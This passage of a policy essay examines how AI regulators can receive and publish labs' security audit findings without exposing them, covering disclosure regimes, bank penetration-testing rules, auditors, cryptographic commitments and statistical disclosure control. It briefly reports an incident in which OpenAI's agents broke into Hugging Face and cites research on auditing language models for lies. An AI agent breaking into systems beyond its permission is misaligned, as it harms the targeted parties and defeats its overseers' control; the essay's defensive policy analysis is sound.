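EternalBlue, a tool built by the National Security Agency, shows how much harm a government can cause by keeping a software flaw secret. The tool exploited a flaw in how Windows shares files, and the agency used it for more than five years, according to former officials who spoke to the Washington Post. The agency warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put EternalBlue online.

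Many organisations hadn't installed the patch. In May, North Korean hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, which locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health service trusts. In June, Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, which caused $10 billion of damage, according to a later White House estimate.

EternalBlue shows that an agency can keep a dangerous flaw secret for years because it is useful, and then lose control of it. The NSA found this flaw itself, though, so the case isn't evidence that governments abuse what companies report to them. An agency can also reveal a flaw by using it. The security company Symantec found that a Chinese group was using versions of related NSA tools by March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers had published anything, and thought the group might have copied them from an American attack.

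### One lab is a different kind of target

The main argument for disclosure inside the American process is that keeping a Windows flaw secret also leaves the government's own hospitals and ministries exposed. That argument does not apply to a weakness in a foreign lab's security. If a European intelligence service learned that 400 researchers at an American lab could copy the model weights, it could keep quiet without putting any European computers at risk.

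The lab's own government has a reason to want the weakness fixed, because a rival state might otherwise use it to take the model. It also has easier ways to get what it wants, since it can buy access to the model and can often use a legal order to obtain what foreign customers type into it. For an American lab reporting to the US government, deliberate misuse therefore seems less likely than an ordinary leak.

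The equities process wouldn't protect the lab in either case. Its charter excludes weaknesses caused by poor configuration, and that exclusion would probably cover both Heron's password and the 400 researchers. The process also decides whether to tell the maker about a flaw, but a lab already knows what its own audit found. The risk to the lab is that someone uses the finding before the lab repairs it, and no board reviews that.

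A finding about one lab is also less useful to most spies than a good Windows flaw, which works against thousands of targets for years. Heron's password opens only one server, and only until someone changes it. But a spy who wants a leading AI model needs to succeed only once.

The danger grows when a lab reports to several governments. An American lab may soon have to report security information to the US federal government, several states and the European Commission, and may share more with Britain. Friendly governments do spy on each other's companies. In 2013 Der Spiegel reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that Britain's GCHQ had hacked Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecoms company. There is no evidence that any ally has used a lab's reports to target its models. But countries without a leading lab have an obvious motive, which will grow stronger if the US government again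 delays their access to new models.

The outside security reviews that signatories of the EU's AI code pass on can include weaknesses that nobody has exploited, which makes the code closer in this respect to China's rule than to the Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission isn't an intelligence service, and the AI Act binds it to confidentiality. These safeguards don't extend to member states' spy agencies, because the EU's treaties leave national security to each country.

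### Bans, separation and delay

The simplest remedy is a law that forbids officials to use a lab's audit findings for spying. It would deter officials who are unsure what the rules allow, and give whistleblowers a law to cite. It would be hard to enforce, because evidence of a violation would normally be classified. It would also bind only the government that passed it. The EU would struggle to impose such a ban on its members' intelligence services, which may be part of the reason legislators didn't adopt the experts' proposal.

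Separating the regulator from the intelligence services works better if the law also controls who receives copies of the reports. China's industry ministry is separate from its intelligence service, but reports can pass from one to the other in two steps. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps companies defend themselves, is part of GCHQ. The US Commerce Department, which would receive labs' audits under the FRONTIER Act, sits on the equities board alongside the CIA and the Pentagon. That needn't lead to misuse, but the department should have a written rule against submitting a lab's findings to the board. CISA set a precedent in 2020, when it promised not to submit to the equities process any flaw it received through a new programme for reporting weaknesses in federal agencies' own systems.

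Reporting weaknesses only after they are fixed is the one remedy that doesn't depend on trusting the recipient. It suits Heron, but it would mean the regulator didn't learn about the 400 researchers for two years.

| Remedy | Heron's password, fixed in days | 400 researchers with access, fixed in two years |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban on intelligence use** | Spies have little time to break it | Spies have two years to break it unnoticed |
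| **Separate agencies** | Helps if nobody forwards the report that week | Has to survive reorganisations and new officials |
| **Report after repair** | Costs the regulator a few days | Keeps the regulator from supervising the repair |
| **Less detail for riskier recipients** | "A factory password, now changed" is enough | The number of people and the deadline are enough; their names and teams aren't needed |

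Microsoft's approach, in the last row, seems the most practical for a lab that reports to several governments. The lab could ask each government whether its law requires the regulator to share findings with other agencies, and send less to those that say yes. This works only where the law lets the lab choose how much to send. A regulator with the power to demand the full report could refuse the shorter version, and foreign officials might fairly object to getting less than the US government.

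A lab could also make misuse easier to detect by using a different code name for Heron in each government's copy and setting up an empty decoy server under each name. If someone searched the lab's network for one of those names, the lab would know which government's copy they had read. The lab should tell the regulators that it uses code names and decoys, since misleading them could be a crime. The decoys wouldn't show whether the regulator's own government or a thief had used the copy, and a careful spy who knew about them might avoid them. They also wouldn't protect the 400 researchers, because a spy can approach any of them without touching the network.

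## Can a regulator check a lab's security without keeping the full findings?

A regulator can check much of a lab's security without keeping the full findings, because officials can look at evidence without storing it. European bank supervisors already oversee simulated attacks on banks, and they can ask for reports that leave out details such as machine names. But a dishonest lab could cheat under any of these methods. A regulator that stores less must also be able to get the details when it needs them.

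### Reading the report at the lab

The simplest method is to send inspectors to read the full report on the lab's premises. They would learn everything about Heron, the imaginary backup server with the factory password, but could write only "factory password on a device holding weights, repair due Friday" in their notes. Before the notes leave the building, a second official should check them for anything an attacker could use. The lab shouldn't do this check, because it could remove whatever embarrassed it. After the breach at the Comptroller's office led some banks to stop sending files, US bank regulators moved towards on-site reading.

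A view-only data room is the online equivalent. The lab puts documents on a website where inspectors can read them but not download or print them, and the site records who opened each page. This saves travel, but an inspector can still photograph the screen, and a hacker who takes over an inspector's account can read whatever the inspector can. So a description of a working route to the model weights is better kept in the building. The lab can also see from the site's records which pages interested the inspectors.

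A dishonest lab could show inspectors an edited report or mark weaknesses as fixed when they aren't. Inspectors can ask the testing firm whether the report is genuine, and they can check a random sample of the repairs on the real systems. If a lab says it has fixed 200 findings but is lying about 20 of them, inspectors who check 15 at random have about an 81% chance of catching at least one lie, and checking 30 raises the chance to about 97%. The regulator then needs to keep only the list of checks and their results. However, random checks can't reveal a weakness that the lab left off its list of findings.

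On-site access is also of little use if the lab decides what inspectors may ask. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report. An inspector with legal powers should be able to follow up on an unexpected answer.

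### How European supervisors oversee a simulated attack

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires the most important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests. The testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the firm and try to break into the systems it uses every day. Article 26 of the act, reproduced in the European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), normally requires a test at least every three years.

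The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). They follow TIBER-EU, a testing method that the European Central Bank (ECB) first published in 2018. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains how to carry out each step but is not legally binding.

The test begins with a letter from the authority. The bank forms a small control team and gives the test a code name. Normally, only this team and senior management know about the test. The bank has six months from the letter to propose which functions to test, and the authority must approve the list. The authority assigns test managers, who follow the test throughout and can stop the bank from hiring unqualified testers.

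An outside intelligence firm then researches who might attack the bank and how. Its report covers any staff passwords it finds, software that attackers could exploit and, where relevant, ways into the bank's buildings. The control team chooses at least three attack scenarios and submits the report to the test managers for approval.

The attack itself lasts at least 12 weeks. The bank's defenders don't know that it is a test. The testers report to the control team and the test managers every week. If the testers get stuck, the control team can help them, for example by giving them access to an internal network, so they have time to test the defences further in.

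The testers send their full report to the control team within four weeks of the end of the attack, and the control team passes it to the defenders and the test managers. The test managers may ask for a version without "sensitive information", which includes anything an attacker could readily use. The ECB's examples are machine names and internet addresses. The defenders write their own report on what they noticed, and the testers and defenders replay the attack together within ten weeks of its end.

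Once the authority accepts both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) says detailed technical findings are "for the entity only", so they don't belong in the summary. The repair plan must cover every finding, with its cause, proposed remedy, expected completion date, the people responsible and the risk of doing nothing.

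Finally, the authority issues an attestation. The model text in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) confirms that the bank took part and that the test followed the rules. It lists the dates, the functions tested and the documents the authority examined, but does not include how well the bank did. A bank whose defenders missed everything can therefore get the same attestation as one whose defenders caught the testers on the first day. Authorities in other EU countries can rely on the attestation instead of demanding their own test.

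If an AI lab went through the same process, the documents might describe Heron like this:

| Document | Who receives it | What it might say about Heron |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers' full report** | Control team and defenders | Heron's name, its address and the steps for logging in |
| **Testers' report without sensitive information** | Test managers, if they ask for this version | "A backup server accepted its factory password" |
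| **Summary** | Senior management and the authority | "Testers reached critical backups because of poor password control" |
| **Repair plan** | The authority and the lab's supervisor | "Replace every factory password by 30 June; head of infrastructure responsible" |
| **Attestation** | The lab, and other authorities that rely on the test | Nothing |

The authority therefore learns a lot during the test and can keep much less afterwards. But its test managers have to ask for the cleaned version, or they will receive the full one. The regulation doesn't offer a cleaned version of the intelligence report, which might contain working passwords, or of the repair plan, although the TIBER-EU framework does offer one for the plan. Testers must securely delete any passwords and keys they obtained, but the regulation sets no deadline for the authority to delete its own files. An AI regulator that copied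 this system should make the cleaned version the default and look at the intelligence report only on the lab's premises.

A dishonest bank could try to leave its weakest system out of the test or tip off its defenders. The authority approves the scope, which makes it harder to leave a system out, though officials may not know which system is weakest. A bank that tips off its defenders can lose its attestation. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which covers the largest banks, the ECB can also end a test that breaks the rules and require the bank to repeat it. A bank would struggle to hide a serious finding by leaving it out of its summary, because the test managers hear from the testers every week and can demand any other information about the test.

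### The British version

The Bank of England has run a similar programme, called CBEST, since 2014. A test usually takes nine to twelve months, including about 14 weeks for the penetration-testing phase. As in the EU, banks don't pass or fail the test. The regulator uses the reports to judge a bank's security, then follows its repairs, often for six to twelve months or longer.

The main difference is that British banks must remove technical details before sharing the report, whether or not the regulator asks. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* lists server names, command lines and staff names among the details to remove. An online version of the guide, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, says banks should share documents "unredacted (unless otherwise required)". The two instructions are compatible if banks remove only the listed details, but a bank that wanted to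 hide more could exploit the ambiguity.

The British guide has two good answers to that. Banks must give the regulator every draft and final document from the testers on request, so officials can compare what the testers first wrote with what the bank submitted. The testers must also report the bank if they suspect it of manipulating the test. The guide's examples of manipulation include excluding vulnerable systems, warning the security team, altering the final report and pressing the testers for a favourable result. Because the bank hires the testers, reporting it risks damaging their relationship with a client, but the duty to report also gives them a good reason to refuse when the bank pressures them.

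Either system would need some changes for AI labs. A bank's test focuses on services whose failure would hurt customers or the financial system, whereas a lab's test should focus on whether someone could copy the weights. The ECB calls its tests "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments", so a lab that adds a new data centre every few months would need checks more often than every three years.

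### Leaving the details with an auditor

A regulator can also leave the details with a licensed auditor. The auditor examines the lab, keeps the evidence and tells the regulator in a certificate whether the lab meets a standard. This certificate is a judgement on the lab's security, unlike a TIBER-EU attestation. The regulator might keep only the certificate, a list of overdue repairs and the auditor's reasons for any serious doubt.

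The certificate is only as reliable as the auditor's access and independence allow. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the lab says. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they want the leading labs to reach level 2 soon. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the lab only at level 4, and Brundage and colleagues don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet. So for now, a regulator that relies on a certificate has to accept that a determined lab could have fooled the auditor.

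How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's inner workings the auditors could see, how many queries they could make, and how much computing capacity they had. More queries and capacity helped most in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Seeing inside the model was decisive for catching a developer who passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting lies by language models, a little inside access was crucial, but more access did not always help with new kinds of lie.

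These experiments tested audits of models, many of them tiny, so they don't show how much access a security auditor needs. But the substitution task resembles a trick a lab could play on a security auditor, such as presenting a well-protected server as Heron. An auditor who sees only what the lab sends would probably miss the trick, while one who can log in to the network and choose which server to examine has a much better chance of catching it.

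A lab could also deceive the regulator by choosing a lenient auditor or threatening to switch auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop labs from shopping around, and that people wait before moving between labs and audit firms. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw a firm's accreditation. That body could repeat a few audits at the labs each year without collecting the reports.

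Under this arrangement, the sensitive findings can still be stolen from the auditor. An auditor with several labs as clients would be as attractive a target as a regulator, and a private firm may have weaker defences than a government department. Leaving the detailed evidence at each lab would be safer. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share. The ECB, in its guide for large banks, tells them to include rules on storing data, destroying it and reporting breaches in their contracts with testers. An AI regulator could make the same terms a condition of an auditor's licence.

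### A fingerprint of the report

If the report stays with the lab, the lab might quietly change it later. A hash commitment lets the regulator detect this while storing only 64 characters. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same fingerprint.

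Suppose an auditor finishes a report on 1 March that describes Heron. The auditor's computer picks a long random number, puts it in front of the report and runs both through SHA-256, a standard hash function:

**Fingerprint = SHA-256(random number followed by report)**

The auditor sends the fingerprint to the regulator, and the lab keeps the report and the random number. In November, someone steals the weights through Heron, and the lab insists that the audit never mentioned the server. The regulator demands the report and the random number and repeats the calculation. The result will match the fingerprint from March only if the report is unchanged, so the regulator can tell if the lab has deleted the page about Heron.

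The random number stops a thief from guessing what was fingerprinted. The SHA-256 fingerprint of the word "admin" always begins with 8c6976e5. If Heron's password was "admin" and the regulator stored its fingerprint without a random number, a thief could look up the password in seconds. A whole report is harder to guess, but the lab may have published most of it. Suppose the published version leaves out only the name of the one data centre, out of twelve, that doesn't limit outgoing data. A thief with the regulator's fingerprint could find the name by filling in each one, in at most twelve tries. With a random number of 256 binary digits in front of the report, the thief would also have to guess that number, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

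The auditor can also make a separate fingerprint for each finding, each with its own random number. The regulator could then demand a single finding, such as finding 14, and verify it without seeing the others. The regulator would also know how many findings there were, so the lab couldn't drop one unnoticed.

The regulator learns nothing about the lab's security when it receives a fingerprint. The fingerprint also can't show that the report was honest when the auditor wrote it. If the lab sends the fingerprint itself, it could prepare a harsh report and a mild one, and send only the mild one's fingerprint. The auditor should therefore send it directly. A lab could also claim to have lost the report or the random number, and nobody can rebuild a report from its fingerprint. Losing a report would have to be a violation in itself, with a penalty large enough that a lab never gains by it.

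### Proving that a flaw exists without describing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. A standard illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who thinks they are identical. The friend hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether he swapped them. A person who couldn't see a difference would guess right half the time, so the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend knows that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

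The same idea works for software. A tester wants to prove that they know an input that makes a program reveal secret data, without showing the input. The tester's computer writes out one run of the program as a long list of equations, with some for each processor step, and commits to the hidden values in them. The regulator's computer then makes random checks. If the claim is false, at least one equation fails, and the checks will almost certainly detect the failure.

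DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for much of this work through a programme called SIEVE. In 2021 it announced that the company Galois had proved that a small program that converts images for the Game Boy Advance contained a known flaw. The proof took about eight minutes. Another company, Trail of Bits, worked on programs for a simple processor used in small devices.

By 2023 Galois researchers and a colleague had built Cheesecloth, a tool that handled old versions of much larger programs. They used it to prove that FFmpeg, which processes video, had a flaw, and that the OpenSSL encryption library had Heartbleed, a famous flaw that let attackers read servers' memory. The Heartbleed proof covered a run of more than a million processor steps, a large advance on the image converter, but a modern processor takes that many steps in about a thousandth of a second. To handle a run that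 long, Cheesecloth also revealed some information about which parts of the program ran, and that could help an attacker find an unrepaired flaw.

General-purpose proof systems have since become much faster, largely because blockchain companies need them. In May 2025 the company Succinct reported that it could prove the calculations in most blocks of Ethereum, a public blockchain, in under 12 seconds each, using a large cluster of graphics processors. Those proofs show that a calculation is correct but don't necessarily hide its inputs, so proofs that keep a security flaw secret may not be as fast. No regulator seems to have used a zero-knowledge proof in a security audit.

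The method would suit a tester who finds a flaw in the lab's own software for handling weights. The regulator would learn that the flaw is real and could keep the proof without learning how to exploit the flaw. After the repair, the lab could prove that the same hidden input no longer works, although a slightly different one might. Both sides have to agree on exactly which program the proof is about, but a dishonest lab could supply a version that it doesn't run.

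The method suits Heron less well because it proves facts about calculations, and a factory password is a fact about a machine in an office. The same problem applies to the earlier example of the 400 researchers who can copy the weights. The lab could prove that a hidden list contains only 50 names, but not that its systems use that list.

Neither kind of cryptography can prove that an audit was complete. If the auditor never visited one of the lab's offices, the report's fingerprint will still match. A proof that one flaw exists doesn't show how many others there are. To show that nothing is missing, the lab would have to prove something about every server it owns, including any it has forgotten or hidden, and someone still has to look for those.

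### What a regulator loses by keeping no records

A regulator that keeps almost nothing may struggle to do its job. To fine a lab, it needs evidence that a court will accept. To see whether security is improving, it must compare this year's findings with last year's. If someone steals a model, legislators will ask what the regulator knew and when, and officials with no files could say that nobody told them. Freedom-of-information requests wouldn't cover a report that stayed at the lab.

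The regulator can avoid much of this by keeping a short record of its own. For each finding, it could store a number, the type of weakness, the severity, the deadline, the date of repair and the reasons for any decision. If 400 researchers could copy the weights last year and 380 can this year, those two figures are enough to show that the lab has made little progress. The record would still interest a spy, but it would contain no server names or attack instructions.

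For the rest, the law can require the lab to preserve the full report, as the FRONTIER Act would. A fingerprint of the report would let the regulator check that the lab had done so. The regulator also needs the right to recall the report quickly, as British and EU financial authorities can with test documents. Courts, inspectors general and the relevant legislative committees should be able to use the same right, so that they can examine the regulator as well as the lab.

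Recall fails if the lab goes bankrupt, loses its files in an attack or spends a year fighting the request in court. Split custody keeps the report available in these cases. The auditor encrypts a copy of the report and splits the key into three shares, held by the audit firm, the regulator and an inspector general. Any two holders can open the report without the lab's help, but a single share reveals nothing.

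Suppose the key is 7. The auditor draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 5x, and gives each custodian one point on it: (1, 12), (2, 17) and (3, 22). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. A custodian with only one point can draw a line from it to any number on the axis, so the key could be any of them. Real systems apply the same principle with very large numbers and slightly different arithmetic.

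If each organisation has a 2% chance of losing its files in a given year (the invented figure used earlier), keeping four readable copies, one at the lab and one with each of three custodians, gives a 7.8% yearly chance of a leak. With split custody, a thief who doesn't rob the lab has to break into two of the three custodians, and the chance of that is about 0.12%. Including the lab's own copy, the total is about 2.1%. The true figure would be somewhat higher, since two custodians might use the same faulty software. The protection also ends once two custodians open the report, so they should open it on an isolated machine and delete the readable copy when the case is over.

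A report in split custody takes longer to open than an ordinary file, and a regulator in an emergency might need the details within an hour. The custodians could practise opening a dummy report a few times a year. If they couldn't open it in time, the regulator would have a good argument for keeping the most urgent findings itself until the lab had fixed them.

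## What can a public summary say when there are only a few labs?

A regulator that supervises only a few AI labs can't say much about them without revealing which lab it means, because everyone knows which companies they are and each lab can subtract its own figures from a published total. It can usually tell the public more by naming each lab and leaving out the technical details, but California's law requires public summaries to keep the labs anonymous.

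### California's annual report

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to report to the legislature and the governor every year on critical safety incidents, starting on 1 January 2027. Each report must give "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the office has reviewed since the previous report. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that other laws forbid the office to disclose. Cal OES lists its reports to the legislature on its website, so the public will probably be able to read these too.

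Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review anyone else's. If an outside testing firm reported an incident and the office never reviewed it, the incident would be missing from the annual report, and readers wouldn't know.

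The law doesn't require a published figure to cover a minimum number of incidents or companies. This may matter little at first, because the law defines critical safety incidents so narrowly that there may be none to report. An incident serious enough to count would probably be in the news already, and readers could match it to the company. If the report lists zero incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether there were none or nobody reported them.

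### Five labs and one total

A regulator that published figures on security weaknesses would have larger numbers to work with, but those numbers could still reveal information about a single lab. Suppose it counts the critical findings that five labs haven't yet repaired. Lab A has 16, Lab B has 5, Lab C has 1, and Labs D and E have none. The regulator publishes only the total, 22.

Lab B subtracts its own 5 findings from the total and learns that no other lab can have more than 17, which is within 7% of Lab A's true figure. Lab B can't tell from the total alone that one lab has nearly all of the remaining findings, since two labs might have eight or nine each. But staff move between labs and talk, so Lab B may already know which lab is struggling.

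A firm that audits Labs B, C, D and E could subtract their findings from the total and get exactly 16 for Lab A. SDCTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, part of a handbook for European statistical offices, gives a similar example in which a financial adviser to three mining companies works out the turnover of a fourth. The handbook also warns that a company that expects this to happen may refuse to answer the next survey or give inaccurate figures. A lab might likewise press its auditor to call fewer findings critical.

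Statistical offices use three kinds of rule to decide whether a total is safe to publish. A minimum-count rule normally requires at least three contributors, because with two, each can work out the other's figure. A dominance rule blocks a total if the largest contributors account for too much of it. The p-percent rule tests whether the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest one's figure too closely. It blocks publication if:

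**total − largest − second largest < p% of the largest**

The limits in the table are examples.

| Rule | Calculation for the five labs | Safe to publish? |
|---|---|---|
| **At least three contributors** | Five labs | Yes |
| **Largest lab has at most 90%** | 16 ÷ 22 = 73% | Yes |
| **Two largest labs have at most 90%** | 21 ÷ 22 = 95% | No |
| **p-percent rule, p = 10** | 22 − 16 − 5 = 1, which is less than 1.6 | No |
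| **p-percent rule, p = 5** | 22 − 16 − 5 = 1, which is more than 0.8 | Yes |

The handbook recommends the p-percent rule and says that offices must keep the value of p secret. With the five labs, for example, if Lab B knew that the regulator used p = 5, it could infer from the publication of the total that its upper limit of 17 findings for the largest lab was at least 5% too high. The largest lab could then have at most 17 ÷ 1.05, or about 16.2, findings. Since findings come in whole numbers, Lab B could lower its limit to 16, which is the largest lab's actual count.

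The number of contributors can also be sensitive. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics cannot reveal exactly how many businesses contributed to a figure if there are fewer than five, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026). An AI regulator following that rule couldn't disclose that only three labs had open findings.

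When a figure fails these tests, statisticians often leave it out, but readers may be able to recover it. If the regulator publishes the total of 22 findings, with 14 on access and 3 on physical security, but withholds the figure for monitoring, anyone can work out that it is 5.

Comparing two years can expose a newcomer in the same way. Suppose a sixth lab joins the next year with 13 open critical findings, while Lab A repairs four and nothing else changes. The total rises from 22 to 31, so a reader might guess that the newcomer has about nine. If the regulator adds that the original five labs went from 22 to 18, the reader can subtract 18 from 31 and get 13. The Government Analysis Function calls this differencing. In its example, a table for ages 15 to 19 and another for ages 15 to 18 together reveal the figures for 19-year-olds. A regulator has to check each new figure, including comparisons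 that seem helpful, against everything it has already published.

Replacing names with letters hides little in such a small group. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* labels them Platforms A to D in its results table. All four produced information that could help someone carry out an attack, so the letters hide only which platform produced what. GAO's prompts also triggered the companies' safeguards, so a company might find the test in its own records and work out which letter refers to its platform.

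### Ranges, longer periods and bigger groups

The simplest way to blur the total is to publish a range. If the regulator says the five labs have between 20 and 29 open critical findings, Lab B can conclude only that no other lab has more than 24, which is 50% above Lab A's true figure. But the public couldn't see an improvement from 29 to 20, and a fall from 20 to 19 would look like real progress because it would move the total into a lower range.

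Adding up several years helps only if different labs do badly in different years. Suppose the figures of 16, 5, 1, 0 and 0 count only new findings, so that an unrepaired weakness isn't counted again each year. If each lab has the same number every year, the three-year total is 66. Lab B can subtract its own 15 and work out that Lab A has at most 51. Lab A has 48, so this limit is proportionally as close as before. If the pattern moves along by one lab each year, the three-year figures are 16, 21, 22, 6 and 1. The lab with 21 can then work out only that the lab with 22 has at most 45, which is about twice the true figure.

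The periods also mustn't overlap. If the regulator published a new three-year total every year, the change between consecutive totals would equal the newest year's figure minus the figure for the year that dropped out. A reader who knew the dropped year's figure could calculate the newest one.

The regulator could instead pool the labs' findings with those of a larger group, such as cloud companies. If 20 cloud companies had 180 open critical findings, the combined total would be 202, and Lab B would learn almost nothing about Lab A. But the public would also learn almost nothing about the labs. If the labs' findings doubled from 22 to 44, the combined total would rise by only 11%, and readers would probably assume the cloud companies were responsible. Some companies, such as Google, run both an AI lab and a cloud business. SDCTools advises combining the figures of businesses with the same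 owner before applying the rules, since otherwise a total might seem to have several contributors when it has only one.

### Adding random noise

Differential privacy is a more rigorous way to blur a total. The regulator adds a random number to the total before publishing it, so that any given result is almost as likely with or without any one lab. A privacy parameter, ε, limits how much that likelihood can differ. With ε = 1, including or removing a lab can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues) gives a traditional rule of thumb that ε should be 1 or less.

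The amount of noise depends on how much one lab can change the total. If the regulator caps each lab's count at 20, one lab can change it by at most 20. With the standard method, called Laplace noise, the spread of the noise is:

**Standard deviation = √2 × cap ÷ ε = 1.41 × 20 ÷ 1 ≈ 28**

Differential privacy works badly for five labs because the standard deviation of the noise it adds would be larger than the total number of findings, which is 22. The published figure would be negative about one time in six, and one time in three it would be wrong by more than 22. For 1,000 companies with 4,400 findings between them, the same standard deviation would be only about 0.6% of the total, which is why the method works well for a census.

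Publishing every year makes it worse, because the loss of privacy adds up. To keep ε at 1 over five annual reports, the regulator could use only 0.2 a year, and the standard deviation would rise to 141. If it chose a much larger ε, such as 10, the standard deviation would be only 2.8, but one lab's figures could change the probability of a result by a factor of 22,000, so the privacy guarantee would be very weak. According to NIST, Gary Howarth, one of the scientists behind the US government's guidelines on the method, says that small groups "tend to stand out more" and may need more noise.

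Differential privacy also doesn't protect the original figures in the regulator's files. As Near and colleagues point out, someone who hacks the server where the data is stored may get it without the noise.

### Adding up figures that nobody can see

*SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes a system, built by researchers at MIT, that removes the central file by computing totals from companies' encrypted data. Each company encrypts its figures before sending them, and the server adds them up without being able to read them. No one can read the encrypted result until every company uses its own key, so any company can refuse to unlock anything except the agreed total.

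SCRAM uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, to add numbers the server can't read. A simpler method can do the same. Each pair of labs agrees on a secret random number, which one lab adds to its figure and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose these adjustments come to +37 for Lab A, −12 for Lab B, +40 for Lab C, −50 for Lab D and −15 for Lab E. The server receives 53, −7, 41, −50 and −15, and can't learn anything about any single lab from them. Because the adjustments cancel out, the five numbers add up to 22, the same total as the labs' original figures.

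MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports that seven large companies contributed data on 50 security incidents in the first trial, though a later paper by some of the same researchers gives the number of companies as six. Three kinds of failure had each cost the group more than $1 million: failures to stop malware, failures to block communication through unauthorised ports (the numbered channels that programs use on a network), and poor management of activity logs. Every company said it already blocked unauthorised ports, yet the group had still lost money to failures of that defence, which is useful information that the companies might not have admitted openly.

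The trial also had practical problems. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that staff had to enter the data by hand on machines with no network connection, that the system could do little more than count and add, and that one company formatted its data wrongly. Such mistakes are hard to correct when nobody can see the individual figures. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* reports that several other companies wanted to see the first results before contributing.

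A later trial with 25 companies shows that encryption doesn't stop someone from estimating an individual loss by subtraction. *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, describes the trial, which collected data on incidents between January 2021 and June 2023. Three companies reported four incidents, which cost $580,000 in total. SCRAM's output also showed that two of them had lost between $50,000 and $500,000 each, and the third between $5,000 and $50,000. To estimate the largest loss, the researchers subtracted the others' likely losses from the total and settled on $450,000.

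The other company in the higher band could have made a better estimate. If it had lost $100,000, it could work out that the largest loss was between $430,000 and $475,000. It wouldn't necessarily know whose loss that was, because there were 25 companies. With five labs, a lab in the same position would have a much better chance of guessing.

*Advancing SCRAM* (Magrefty, 2024), an MIT thesis, demonstrated the problem more generally by using linear programming to find the highest and lowest values each hidden figure could have, given the published totals. SCRAM's results revealed sensitive information about individual companies, and existing privacy methods were inadequate for such small groups. An earlier MIT thesis, *Beyond Cryptography* (Pence, 2022), had also looked for an alternative to differential privacy because SCRAM had few contributors and its users could tolerate little noise.

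One of Magrefty's proposed remedies turns each number into yes-or-no questions and uses randomised response, in which people sometimes give a false answer by chance. In a basic version, each lab might answer "Do you have more than ten open critical findings?" truthfully three times out of four. A "yes" from any one lab would prove little, and the regulator could correct for the false answers on average. With only five labs, though, the regulator's estimate of how many labs had more than ten would typically be wrong by about two. Magrefty's version is designed for small groups and may do better, but even a good method can't both conceal each lab's answers and describe a group of five precisely.

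SCRAM could still help labs compare themselves privately without creating a central file for hackers to steal. But a regulator has to know which lab has the 16 findings to make that lab fix them.

### Naming the organisation without the recipe

Britain had to publish findings about a single company when it assessed Huawei's telecoms equipment. A Huawei-funded centre in Banbury examined the company's products. A board led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre supervised the work and published annual reports that named Huawei throughout. In 2019 the board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks, and that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems raised the year before. The Banbury centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British telecoms operators, but the public report didn't explain how to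 exploit them.

The board did include some technical evidence. It reported that one version of a product's software contained 70 full copies of four different versions of the OpenSSL encryption library, some of them old. This showed that Huawei didn't manage its software properly. It might also have encouraged an attacker to try known OpenSSL flaws, but anyone with access to the software could have found the copies. Similar detail about a lab's private systems would be riskier.

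GAO often publishes a public version of a report that it has first given to officials in confidence. In June 2018 it sent the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention a restricted report with 195 recommendations on computer security. In the public version, released that December, GAO reported that the agency had carried out 102 of the 184 technical recommendations and partly carried out one of the 11 on security management. Readers could see that the agency was fixing individual faults faster than it was changing how it managed security, but not which faults remained. GAO could safely publish the exact numbers because it named the agency and so had no anonymity to protect.

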